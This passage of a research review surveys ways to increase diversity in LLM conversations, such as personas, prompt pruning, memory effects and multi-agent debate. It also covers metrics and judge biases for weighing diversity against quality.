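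Four successive choices from lists of five options allow 625 combinations. Choosing ancient Rome as the setting can also bring up gladiators or a conspiracy in the senate, which might never appear in a general list of story ideas.

The table shows how many Gacha replies from Claude Opus 4.8 it took to match the variety of 256 replies from each of the other methods. The requests were open-ended chat messages, and only replies above a minimum quality counted.

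| Method | Gacha replies that match 256 replies |
|---|---|
| Plain lists | about 55 |
| Random personas | about 23 |
| Verbalized sampling | about 12 |
| Random strings | about 7 |

Personas did much better than random strings, which suggests that the random part of a prompt should be meaningful. The source of the randomness also matters. Gacha Decoding gave more variety even when the model always output its most likely token, because the important choices came from a random number generator. It also produced some kinds of answers that the other methods didn't. When asked repeatedly for a horror story set in a Singapore apartment, Claude wrote several in the second person with Gacha Decoding, but only third-person stories with the other methods.

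A second model can write the varying part of the prompt. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes a short hint for each request. The training rewarded hints that led a small Qwen model to produce new, good and varied answers. With the same hints, four commercial models produced 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct answers. Users can't improvise this method, because it depends on a specially trained model, but the model that answers needs no changes.

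Multilingual prompting puts the same request in several languages and then translates the answers into one. It assumes that the training text in each language has its own stock images, examples and assumptions. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) lists it with verbalized sampling and random strings as a prompting method for diversity, but Geng and colleagues left it out of their comparison. A fair test would have to compare the answers after translation, since embeddings of the untranslated answers might differ because of language rather than meaning. It would also have to check that the translations are accurate, because mistranslation adds unwanted variety.

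The results for personas, strings, chained choices and hints all come from single replies. In conversations, a persona may lose its influence, as when the partisan characters in Taubenfeld and colleagues' study drifted towards the model's default opinion.

### Once at the start or at every turn

A script could use any of these prompts to choose how a conversation begins and then let it run normally. Each conversation would be coherent, but the effect might fade. Suppose the speakers have a 10% chance at every turn of slipping back to the model's usual subject and staying there. A conversation that started on another subject would have a 35% chance of still being away from the usual one after ten turns and only a 4% chance after 30, so most long conversations would end alike despite their different openings.

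Using the prompt at every turn counteracts the drift but creates more chances for a bad reply. If one drawn reply in 20 contradicts the character or abandons the thread, 79% of 30-turn conversations will contain at least one such reply. It also costs more, because writing five candidates per turn means generating 150 messages to use 30.

| Technique | Once at the start | At every turn |
|---|---|---|
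| Verbalized sampling or a plain list | Draw an opening or subject. Separate lists may contain the same few options. | Draw each reply. The speaker may contradict itself. |
| Reworded request | Put it in the system prompt. Every run gets the same new style. | Repeat it with each message. The style may become a mannerism. |
| "Unlike those above" | Show openings from earlier runs and ask for a different one. The model may imitate what it sees. | Ask for a new direction each time. The conversation may never develop a subject. |
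| Random persona | Assign one character per speaker. The character may fade. | Assign a new one each time. The speaker has no stable identity. |
| Another language | Hold the whole conversation in it. The usual subjects may return. | Switch each time. The speakers may start talking about the switching. |
| Random string | Use it to choose the subject. The model may ignore it. | Add a new one each time. Replies may refer to the string itself. |
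| Choices made by software | Draw a setting, aim and sequence of subjects. The speakers may abandon the plan. | Draw the next step from options that fit the last. The choices may not add up to anything. |

Only verbalized sampling and plain lists have direct support for use at every turn. That support comes from the donation dialogues, where only one of the two speakers used them. Apart from this evidence, the risks in the table are predictions. If both speakers drew unusual replies, each one would become context for the next, and the conversation could lose coherence much faster.

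A script could also draw again at a few planned points, for example to give the speakers a new subject every ten turns. The speakers would have time to develop each subject, and the draws would come from outside the model. The new subject would have to stay in the context, though, unlike the passages Kong and colleagues inserted, which had only a brief effect.

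## Changing what the model sees during the conversation

A script can also keep the request the same and change the rest of what the model reads before each turn, by removing old material, reordering it, or adding something new. This doesn't require changing the model, because software already assembles the context for every turn.

### Removing parts of the prompt

Chu and colleagues tested removing background from the prompt in a simulated village where language models play the residents. They chose 20 points at which two residents were about to talk, and had Llama 3 8B play out each conversation ten times from the same saved state. Before every turn, the model received its instructions, the conversation so far and four blocks of background: the speaker's profile (about 70 words), memories (1,300 words), earlier conversations (330 words) and surroundings (70 words). The researchers left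 out one or more blocks and measured how much the ten versions differed. Distinct-3 is distinct-n for sequences of three words.

| Removed | Mean cosine similarity | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.791 | 0.535 |
| Profile | 0.806 | 0.513 |
| Memories | 0.736 | 0.636 |
| Earlier conversations | 0.802 | 0.538 |
| Surroundings | 0.764 | 0.497 |
| Profile, memories and earlier conversations | 0.693 | 0.706 |
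| All four | 0.511 | 0.800 |

Memory was the only block whose removal clearly increased variety by both measures. Removing the profile alone made the conversations slightly more alike. Removing the surroundings alone had mixed effects, but removing them after the other three blocks lowered the similarity from 0.693 to 0.511, probably because they were the last specific thing the ten versions had in common.

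Even one memory can narrow a conversation considerably. When the researchers kept only the memory that most influenced the replies, distinct-3 was 0.595 instead of 0.800. Removing memories had most of its effect in the first few messages, and the effect then levelled off, so the memories seem to have mattered most while the speakers were settling on a subject.

### Adaptive prompt pruning

Removing whole blocks is crude, since a character without memories can't behave much like the same character. Chu and colleagues therefore developed adaptive prompt pruning, which removes individual items, such as single memories. It relies on attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces a new one. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets how much to remove:

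1. The model writes three trial replies from the full prompt. The software gives each item a score for the attention it received, averaged over the three replies.
2. The software sorts the items from the highest score to the lowest.
3. It multiplies the total score by λ to get a target. Going down the list, it removes each item that keeps the running total within the target and skips any item that would exceed it.
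4. The model writes a reply from the shortened prompt.
5. The model checks the reply against the removed items and rates the inconsistency from 1 to 10. If the average of three ratings is above 6.67, the software tries another reply, up to three times. If none passes, it uses the one with the lowest rating.

The instructions and the current conversation always stay in the prompt.

Suppose a café owner's prompt contains a memory of planning a party on Saturday (score 40), a memory of a friend's exam (30), an earlier chat about coffee (20) and the location (10). The scores total 100, so the target is 50 if λ is 0.5. The software first removes the party, which brings the total removed to 40. Removing the exam would raise it to 70 and removing the chat would raise it to 60, both above the target, so they stay. The software also removes the location, which brings the total to exactly 50. If the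 café owner now says she has nothing planned for Saturday, the check should find the contradiction and the software should try another reply.

Oddly, this rule can keep the most influential item and remove all the others. If the party had a score of 70, the total would be 130 and the target 65. The party alone would exceed the target, so the software would keep it and remove the other three items. This is less likely in a real prompt, which has 30 to 45 memories.

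Moderate pruning has a limited effect because the model shifts its attention to the items that remain. At λ = 0.6, the remaining items received 81% of the attention that all the items had received before. Much of the gain in variety came only when λ was close to 1 and almost no items were left.

The contradiction check is also rather unreliable. Llama 3's average inconsistency ratings ranged from 7.02 to 7.88, above the threshold even when nothing had been removed, so many of the rejected replies probably contradicted nothing. Replacing the rejected replies did lower the ratings and kept most of the gain in variety. But generating another reply can't help if someone asks a character what she studies and the answer was in a removed item.

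### The effect on coherence

Chu and colleagues compared pruning at λ = 0.85 with two other methods. One was raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1. The other, which they call sequential generation, was asking the model for ten candidate replies at every turn and picking one at random. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the conversations from 1 to 5.

| Method | Mean cosine similarity | Distinct-3 | Coherence |
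|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.791 | 0.535 | 4.1 |
| Pruned prompt | 0.771 | 0.594 | 4.5 |
| Higher temperature, full prompt | 0.791 | 0.578 | 4.2 |
| Higher temperature, pruned prompt | 0.778 | 0.634 | 4.6 |
| Ten candidates, full prompt | 0.634 | 0.695 | 3.5 |
| Ten candidates, pruned prompt | 0.645 | 0.740 | 4.0 |

Asking for ten candidates reduced similarity nearly eight times as much as pruning did, but coherence fell from 4.1 to 3.5. Both speakers drew their replies from a list, whereas only one did in the simulated donation dialogues, and this may have made it harder to keep the conversation coherent. The replies were also about half as long, which tends to raise distinct-3 and might have made them seem less coherent.

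Pruning raised coherence in every comparison. When the researchers combined it with the ten candidates, coherence recovered to 4.0 and similarity barely changed. The combination looks more useful than pruning alone for someone who wants conversations that differ in meaning.

### Order, padding and famous names

The order of the prompt can matter more than moderate pruning. Chu and colleagues normally put the profile first and the current conversation last. When they reversed the order of the blocks, distinct-3 fell from 0.535 to 0.191 and the speakers began cycling through the same exchange. The last message repeated an earlier one in 66.5% of conversations, up from 7.9%. Mean cosine similarity between embeddings also fell, from 0.791 to 0.747, which by itself would wrongly suggest that variety had increased.

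Repetition in the background material has a similar but weaker effect. With the memories removed, duplicating items in the other blocks to lengthen them to 750 words lowered distinct-3 from 0.636 to 0.556.

The researchers also renamed the two speakers Harry Potter and Severus Snape. This didn't increase variety with the full prompt. When the profile, memories and earlier conversations were removed, it raised distinct-3 from 0.706 to 0.761, but the cosine similarity stayed at 0.693. The names brought in words such as "potion" and "wizard" without making the conversations differ more in overall meaning.

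### Whether the result holds for other models

Chu and colleagues repeated the pruning test with three other small models. Removing all the background lowered similarity by 0.165 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.083 for Gemma 2 9B and only 0.023 for Mistral 7B. Partial pruning made Qwen more repetitive. At λ = 0.9, 39% of its conversations ended with a repeated message, compared with 11% for the full prompt. All of these models date from 2024 and have at most nine billion parameters, so the results may not apply to current models.

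*MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how memory affects six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5. It used real chatbot conversations in which a user revealed a preference, then asked an open question about the same kind of choice in a different situation. For example, someone who writes one type of cloud program in Python might ask which programming language to use for an unrelated project. Each model answered every question ten times, and another model grouped the answers that were equivalent for the user.

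Giving the models the user's full history changed the average number of different answers by about 2%. Memory systems, which store past conversations or extracts from them and retrieve whatever seems relevant, reduced that number by 25%. GPT-6 Sol gave 3.7 different answers without any history, 3.5 with the full history and 2.2 with mem0, the memory system that reduced variety most. Adding an instruction to give diverse responses had little effect.

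This supports Chu and colleagues' finding that memories narrow what a model says, but it suggests that selecting relevant memories narrows replies more than the amount of text does. The averages combine models that responded differently, though. The full history lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's number of answers from 3.6 to 2.9 and raised GLM-5.3-flash's from 3.1 to 3.6. The test used single replies, so it can't show how the effect would develop over a conversation.

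Kong and colleagues' simulations seem to contradict both studies, because removing long-term memory made separate 200-round runs more alike. The results probably differ because the memories came from different sources. Chu and colleagues' ten versions all began with the same memories, which pulled them towards the same subjects. Kong and colleagues' speakers built up their memories during the conversation, so each run had different ones, and removing them removed a source of difference between the runs.

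Adaptive prompt pruning also never removes parts of the current conversation. In free chat between two copies of a model, that conversation makes up nearly all of the context, so the method would have almost nothing to prune.

Removing older messages from the conversation may do little harm in ordinary use. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that in real conversations between people and chatbots, models often replied about as well with a reduced history as with the full one. Adding personal memories doesn't reliably improve replies either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters preferred the reply written with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. The study deliberately favoured pairs in which the memories made a substantial difference.

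### Catching repetition as it happens

Software can also leave the context unchanged until a reply repeats something. Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024), in *Cohesive Conversations*, tried this earlier in the same village, where nearly everyone was talking about "collaboration" by the end of the simulated day. For each new reply, the software searched all earlier messages for similar ones. GPT-3.5 then judged whether the reply was too repetitive and, if so, explained why and wrote a new version with that explanation in its prompt. If a reply was almost identical to an earlier message, the software skipped the judgement and requested a new version. Similar checks looked for contradictions and invented facts about other residents.

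Across 290 conversations, distinct-3 rose from 0.726 to 0.773, even though the messages became longer. The number of conversations mentioning "creativity" fell by up to 47%, and the number mentioning "collaboration" by up to 44%. Generating three replies and keeping the best one didn't raise distinct-3, so the gain didn't come simply from more attempts. In a smaller test on the last tenth of the conversations, leaving the memories out of the rewriting prompt raised distinct-3 slightly further, from 0.919 to 0.931.

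These figures compare different conversations within one simulated day, not repeated runs of the same conversation. The researchers also kept the original memories instead of letting the new conversations create their own. The test therefore can't show whether catching repetition early would have stopped "collaboration" from spreading through the village.

Another option is to delete the repetition from the history. *ACR* (2026) includes a prompt for having a model remove loops, such as three or more similar failed actions, while keeping anything discovered along the way. Loops are easy to recognise in its examples, which involve agents searching rooms and containers, but the start of a loop is harder to identify in a conversation that keeps returning to gratitude.

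Escaping a loop doesn't guarantee a better result. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models revise texts to meet exact requirements, such as a set word count. They found that failed attempts often repeated earlier drafts. Deleting the earlier dialogue while keeping the current draft and the list of errors changed how often models escaped the repetition, but it didn't reliably increase the share of texts that finally met the requirements.

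### Adjusting the instructions at every turn

A script can also change how much a speaker relies on different parts of its prompt. In *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts* (Bo, Hu and Liu, 2026), three speakers discussed land use or education for ten rounds. Each speaker's prompt combined a role, the recent discussion and passages from a set of documents. The researchers scored how much each message differed from the same speaker's previous one, with 1 meaning no resemblance.

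In one version, the prompt gradually shifted emphasis from the documents to the discussion. It also corrected speakers who had ignored either one in the previous round. In the land-use discussions, this raised the score from 0.43 to between 0.45 and 0.54, depending on the strength of the correction.

A fixed rule did better, raising the score from 0.43 to 0.62 for land use and from 0.47 to 0.62 for education. It required speakers to list the main arguments, conflicts and chances for cooperation in the discussion before replying in at most three sentences. Combining this rule with the changing emphasis gave no further gain. The speakers repeated themselves less, but they also objected to each other less often. The study didn't measure whether separate runs became more different.

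### Changing who sees which messages

In a group conversation, the software can choose which of the others' messages each speaker sees. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), five copies of a model wrote answers to creative tasks and revised them over two rounds after reading one another's. A judge then picked one answer. With Qwen3-8B, the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, for scientific ideas from five separate runs was 2.54 when one copy answered alone and 2.47 after an ordinary debate, so debate made the ideas slightly less diverse across runs.

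The researchers then gave each copy a different style of thinking, such as analytical or emotional, and showed it only two of the other four answers. The Vendi score was 2.75 when each copy saw the two answers most similar to its own, 2.88 when it saw two random ones, and 3.04 when it saw the two least similar. Quality ratings were almost the same in all three cases. In a separate comparison with ordinary debate, human raters found the full method's answers more diverse on 35 of 40 tasks.

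Nguyen and colleagues also argue that separate runs can differ only if the speakers within each run keep differing. This requires further assumptions, because the speakers could agree completely within each run but on something different each time. Their experiment is better evidence than the argument, although it had only two rounds of revision, which is much shorter than a long conversation.

Using different models is another way to change what each speaker reads, but the results are mixed:

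- When Bo and colleagues used three different models instead of three copies of Qwen3-8B, the score for avoiding repetition rose from 0.25 to between 0.39 and 0.46. But they tested no other model on its own, so the other two might simply repeat themselves less than Qwen does.
- *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a mixed group without a leader produced more varied ideas than any of the single-model groups on 20 topics.
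- Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups score computer code, job applicants and scientific papers over five rounds. The scores within a group drew closer together in mixed groups as well as single-model ones. This shows that the speakers came to agree, but not that they wrote similar things.

Mixing models doesn't reliably make long conversations differ. Kong and colleagues' mixed groups of three became more alike across long runs, and Sela's mixed groups gained variety only when the models had different default opinions. The idea-generation result is still the most encouraging for someone who wants new content.

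### Bringing in outside material

All the methods so far rearrange what the models have already written or been given. A person, a document or a search result could bring in something the models wouldn't have produced themselves.

Telling speakers to use documents may make them repeat themselves more. When Bo and colleagues emphasized the documents more in their prompts, speakers cited them in 30% of messages instead of 10%, but the score for avoiding repetition fell from 0.43 to 0.30. The software chose passages similar to the recent discussion. If the discussion stayed on one subject, the software probably kept finding much the same passages, which would keep the speakers on that subject.

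Unrelated material may be more useful. In part of Tan and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Luna used four memory systems. When the history contained only the conversation that revealed the user's preference, the model gave 1.2 to 1.4 fewer different answers per question than it did with no memory. With up to 100 unrelated conversations added, it gave 0.4 to 0.9 fewer. The added conversations probably worked by making the preference less prominent, since the model still gave fewer different answers than without memory.

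For runs to differ, the material also has to differ from run to run. If the model writes its own search query, it may write nearly the same one each time and get the same results. If a script instead picked three of 50 articles at random for each run, two runs would share no articles about 83% of the time. Using the same three articles in every run might broaden each conversation, but it would also give all the conversations the same new subjects.

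*SafeTalkCoach* (2026) simulates health conversations between parents and teenagers, and gets some of their variety from scenarios and characters drawn partly from real-world sources. However, it uses this material only to set up the conversation and doesn't add more while the speakers are talking.

None of these studies compared repeated runs of a long conversation with and without added messages from a person, new documents or live search results. Kong and colleagues came closest when they inserted unrelated passages, but these soon left the context. A better test would keep the new material in the history and give the speakers a reason to use it, such as a question they have to answer from it.

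## Weighing diversity against quality

A prompt that makes conversations differ is useful only if they are still worth reading, and diversity scores don't measure that. In one comparison in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025), a base model scored as the most diverse by embedding distance, although very few of the programs it wrote would run.

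Quality scores, conversely, don't penalize repetition. If a model tells one excellent joke ten times, its average quality is still excellent. Most benchmarks can't detect this because they use only one answer per request. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) checked 67 benchmark papers from two conferences and found that over 90% tested models this way.

### Combining the two scores

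One solution is to discard every answer below a quality bar and count the distinct ones that remain:

effective diversity = number of distinct answers above the bar ÷ number of answers collected

Shypula and colleagues applied this idea to 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 programs per task from each model. A program passed if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if they returned the same results on every input, so the evaluation needed no judge.

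*NoveltyBench* instead adds up the quality of new ideas and gives later answers less weight, because a user may stop before reaching them:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × nᵢ × uᵢ

Here k is the number of answers, uᵢ is the quality of answer i from 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 if its idea is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The patience p is the chance that the user asks for another answer after each one, which the researchers set to 0.8. Ten different, perfect answers score 10, while one perfect answer given ten times scores about 2.2.

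Researchers can also keep the two scores separate and plot quality against diversity, with one point for each method or temperature. The points that no other point beats on both scores form the Pareto frontier. If one method's frontier lies above another's everywhere, that method is better. If the frontiers cross, the choice depends on how much quality someone would give up for variety.

Albalak and colleagues plot individual answers and calculate each method's share of the frontier. An answer can be on the frontier just because it is the strangest, however bad it is, so a large share doesn't guarantee good answers. *Beyond Memorization* (Padmakumar, 2025) uses the harmonic mean 2oq/(o + q), where q is quality and o is the share of word sequences that don't appear in the training data. The harmonic mean is low if either q or o is low. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, whereas their average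 is 0.5. But o compares answers only with the training data, so a model could score well by repeating one good, original answer.

### How two prompts can change places

Suppose someone asks for five metaphors about time, one after another. Prompt A is a plain request and produces river, river, thief, river and weaver, with quality ratings of 9, 9, 8, 9 and 8. Prompt B asks for unexpected images and produces five different ones, with ratings of 6, 6, 4, 7 and 5.

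| Measure | Prompt A | Prompt B | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of different ideas | 3 | 5 | B |
| Average quality | 8.6 | 5.6 | A |
| Effective diversity, bar at 5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | B |
| Effective diversity, bar at 7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | A |
| Utility, patience 0.8 | 5.2 | 5.6 | B |
| Utility, patience 0.5 | 5.9 | 5.8 | A |

Neither prompt beats the other on both quality and number of ideas, so both are on the frontier. The order of the answers also affects utility. If prompt A had produced its three different images first, its utility at a patience of 0.8 would be 6.1, and it would beat prompt B. Averaging over many requests reduces the effect of lucky ordering, but researchers still have to choose the bar and the patience. They should do this before seeing the results, based on how people will use the answers.

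Real models also rank differently on diversity and utility. Of the 20 models in *NoveltyBench*, Llama-3.2-1B gave the highest number of distinct answers, averaging 6.74 out of ten, but ranked 15th in utility, at 2.81. Gemma-2-27B averaged only 3.03 distinct answers but had a higher utility, 3.77. A small classifier decided which answers were distinct, and the paper gives its accuracy as 79% in one place and 71% in another.

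Shypula and colleagues found a similar reversal between training stages. When the measure ignored quality, preference-trained models wrote programs and stories that were less diverse in meaning than those from models with only supervised fine-tuning. This comparison used embeddings for the programs and a language model's ratings for the stories. The preference-trained models had higher effective diversity, which accounts for quality, on both tasks. More of their programs ran, although the ones that ran repeated each other more.

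The programming result needs some caution because Shypula and colleagues used a version of the score that compares pairs of programs and counts a working program and a broken one as different. A model that wrote the same working program 16 times and 16 broken ones would score 0.52, while one that wrote the same working program 32 times would score 0. The version for stories avoids this by multiplying the difference between two stories by the quality of each.

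### Who judges quality

Software can test whether a program runs, but someone or something has to judge the quality of a story or conversation. People are the natural choice, but they are slow and often disagree, so researchers tend to use a reward model or ask a language model for a rating. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested both on 2,480 pairs of stories from Reddit. The best general-purpose language model agreed with people's preferences on 73% of pairs, and reward models trained for the task agreed on 78%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

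Reward models and language models are worse at judging between different answers of about equal quality, which are the comparisons that matter most here. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. The models' scores correlated less with the average human rating when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Part of this drop is statistical, since correlations tend to shrink when the answers cover a narrower range of quality.

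A more serious problem for diversity research is that judges may prefer familiar text. Researchers usually measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive token. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared models' verdicts with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The researchers couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, but most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more than people did, regardless of which model had written them.

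This bias could create an apparent trade-off between diversity and quality. Suppose people would give a river metaphor and a less familiar one 7 points each, but the judge gives them 8 and 6. If only responses that score at least 7 count, a prompt that produces five good unfamiliar images would have an effective diversity of zero.

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, found that one open model used as a judge rated stories very differently from people. They collected blind ratings of 100 human-written stories and 100 stories written by five recent models. Human raters gave the two groups almost the same average for creativity, 3.16 and 3.27 out of 5. The judge gave every model-written story a 5 for creativity, so its scores couldn't be used to rank them. Its surprise ratings for the human-written stories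 were almost unrelated to people's ratings.

The judge's scores also fell as perplexity rose. People's ratings showed the same trend, though weakly, so some preference for predictable text may be reasonable. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, raising a small model's temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made its stories much less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In a blind reading of four pairs, the stories written at 1.0 all scored 5 for coherence, while those written at 1.3 scored 2, 3, 4 and 4. A judge would be right to mark down the second group.

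Familiarity doesn't explain all of the bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own answers even among the texts they found most predictable. The effect was clear for programming tasks and slight for health questions. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), differences in perplexity correlated with a judge's preferences at only about −0.3 to −0.4.

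The wording of the question matters as well. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* tested small models with a story and a copy of it with the words in random order. Every model usually chose the real story when asked which was better. When the question was which was more creative, one model chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time, and the other post-trained models chose the real story little more often than chance, or less often. But better judges can recognise useful novelty. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a language model's novelty scores helped predict which passages expert writers preferred.

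*Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted reference judgements to separate bias from real quality. Researchers could do the same for diversity prompts by having people rate a sample of answers to the plain prompt and the new one. If the judge's scores drop much more from the plain prompt to the new one than people's ratings do, part of the apparent loss in quality comes from the judge.

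### Scoring whole conversations

A conversation can fail even if nearly every message is good. If 29 messages score 10 and one scores 0 because a character forgets that her brother is dead, the average is still 9.7. It makes more sense to apply the quality bar to the whole run. A run would pass only if its turns follow from one another, its speakers stay in character, and it keeps to the facts in the prompt. The first formula then becomes

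effective diversity of runs = number of distinct runs that pass every check ÷ number of runs

For example, if 20 runs follow 12 different courses, but only eight runs pass and those follow five courses, the score is 0.25 instead of 0.6.

Simulated users, which are models that play the customer so that developers can test a chatbot, have trouble keeping to the facts. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), each simulated user had a list of things to tell the chatbot. The three models trained to play users had mentioned, on average, 68%, 80% and 90% of the items on their lists by the end of the conversation. Simulated users may also differ from the people they are meant to represent. In *PRISM-X* (2026), they drifted towards their own topics even though they had real participants' profiles, and they varied less than people from one conversation to another.

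Less repetition doesn't always make a conversation more realistic. The real users in the first of these studies repeated 38.8% of the items on their lists, and a third of their messages contained nothing new. People also write short, untidy messages. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), people averaged 9.2 words per turn, compared with 54.6 for an ordinary simulated user. Across 19 features of this kind, the simulated users reproduced 56% of the human distribution on average, and varied personas raised this to 79%.

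A judge may reward the wrong features too. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a language model gave simulated users an average score of 0.851 and the reference dialogues 0.772, partly because its scoring guide favoured longer conversations with more follow-up questions. The scores were almost equal on clarity and awareness of context, which depend less on length.

For simulations, the aim is to match the spread of human endings, not to produce as many different endings as possible. One simple measure adds up the smaller of the two shares for each ending:

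overlap = Σ min(human share, simulated share)

Suppose 70% of human negotiations end in agreement, 20% in continued disagreement and 10% with someone walking out. A simulation that always ends in agreement has an overlap of 0.70. One that produces each ending a third of the time has an overlap of only 0.63 (0.33 + 0.20 + 0.10), although it is far more diverse.

Conversations with simulated users end differently from those with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that in customer-service conversations, chatbots completed the task 63.6% of the time with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who were more polite, patient and forthcoming. Mixing simulators may narrow the gap. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found large differences between people and 24 simulated users,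 but combining simulators with different habits matched people more closely than each did alone.

### Which answers should differ

Whether variety is good depends on the task. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) sort requests into eight categories by what kind of difference would be useful. Dhingra groups tasks by their aim. Agreement is better when the aim is factual accuracy or safety, while variety is usually better when the aim is usefulness or fair representation. The table combines the two approaches.

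| Task | What should stay the same | What can usefully vary |
|---|---|---|
| Question with one correct answer | The answer | Wording |
| Safety advice | Warnings and limits | Wording, and the safe options on offer |
| Character in a conversation | Personality and history | Subjects and remarks |
| Maths problem | The final answer | Method of solution |
| Question about history | The facts | Which aspects to emphasise |
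| Request for one of many valid examples | Correctness | The example |
| Story, joke or metaphor | Fit with the request | Ideas, plot and form |
| Advice or opinion | The facts behind it | Points of view |

General requests for variety don't account for these differences. Jain and colleagues collected five answers to each question. For questions with one correct answer, general methods of increasing diversity produced about two different answers on average, so at least one of the two must have been wrong. When the prompt specified what could vary in that kind of task, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet consistently gave a single answer. For maths problems, the same approach produced two or three different solution methods, while the general request didn't vary the method.

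The researchers also asked people whether 105 pairs of answers were meaningfully different. When language models were told what should vary in each task, their ratings correlated with people's majority verdicts at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for vocabulary. The sample was small, and some of the pairs came from prompts based on the same categories, which may have favoured the language models.

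The case for consistency is strong in medicine and law, where people rely on correct answers and two patients with the same symptoms should get the same warning. Even there, some variety can help. Dhingra gives the example of someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. Every answer should respect the same safe doses and known drug interactions but also offer a range of treatments.

Dhingra argues that conversations should differ between users, but that each conversation should stay consistent with the preferences already expressed in it. If a character loves the sea at turn 3 and has never seen it at turn 20, the contradiction raises the diversity score but makes the story worse.

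Matters of opinion are harder. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid all five times it was asked for the best car to buy in 2023, while eight people named eight different cars. Zhang and colleagues note that any one person would probably repeat the same recommendation if asked again. Consistency is natural in a single adviser, but if millions of people ask the same one, they all hear one view. A consistent answer can also be wrong, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

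### Whether variety costs quality

The results differ partly because researchers add variety in different ways. *Exploring More to Solve More* (2026) compared two methods on diffusion models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it one token at a time. Raising the temperature consistently increased diversity but lowered quality, while steering the model towards different outputs lowered quality less for the same gain in diversity.

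Prompting for diversity can also lower quality, at least in small models. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a method that evolves a set of varied system prompts. In four comparisons with Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, verbalized sampling was slightly more diverse, but its quality was much lower. Padmakumar likewise found that changes made when the model writes, such as different prompts, increased originality but lowered quality. Larger models and post-training improved the balance between the two, which suggests that stronger models have more good alternatives.

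*NoveltyBench* found a more favourable result for one kind of prompt. It compared three models, each answering 100 requests eight times, with eight people. Rewording the request or adding a system prompt that asked for unique answers helped only slightly. Asking for a different answer with the earlier ones still in the context made all three models' answers roughly as diverse as the people's, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro had higher utility scores than the people.

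That last comparison may overstate the quality of the models' answers relative to people's. The eight people were the paper's authors, who often gave answers of a word or two, such as "Jumpy" for the name of a horse. A reward model trained on chatbot answers may give higher scores to the models' fuller explanations even when the idea is no better. The gain in diversity is therefore more convincing than the models' advantage over people in quality.

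Whether researchers see a trade-off can also depend on how they measure diversity and quality. Jain and colleagues found a large trade-off when they compared vocabulary diversity with scores from a general reward model. When they counted only differences that mattered for the task and had language models grade the answers against a checklist, the quality loss was negligible for GPT-4o but more noticeable for the open models. The checklist scores ran only from 1 to 5, so a small decline could have gone undetected.

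*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) combines a base model with its post-trained version. The combination's automatic quality score was 5.85, compared with 5.93 for the post-trained model alone, but four expert raters gave its answers clearly higher marks for quality. They also judged its answers the most creative for 79.6% of the requests from *NoveltyBench* and 61.8% of those from a collection of real chats.

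Training can improve diversity and quality at once. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) rewarded models for answers that were both good and different, which improved the best combinations of quality and diversity they could reach at two model sizes. *PowerFlow* (2026) reports gains in both scores for poems, jokes and stories. This is possible because a model that keeps repeating one answer can vary its answers without losing quality, as long as it has others that are equally good. A trade-off appears once it runs out of good alternatives, which happens sooner for a weak model or a narrow request.

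Nearly all of this evidence comes from single answers. In a conversation, a poor reply also becomes part of the context for every later turn, so it could do more harm. In Chu and colleagues' village, drawing every reply from ten candidates made conversations less coherent, while pruning the prompt improved both diversity and coherence.
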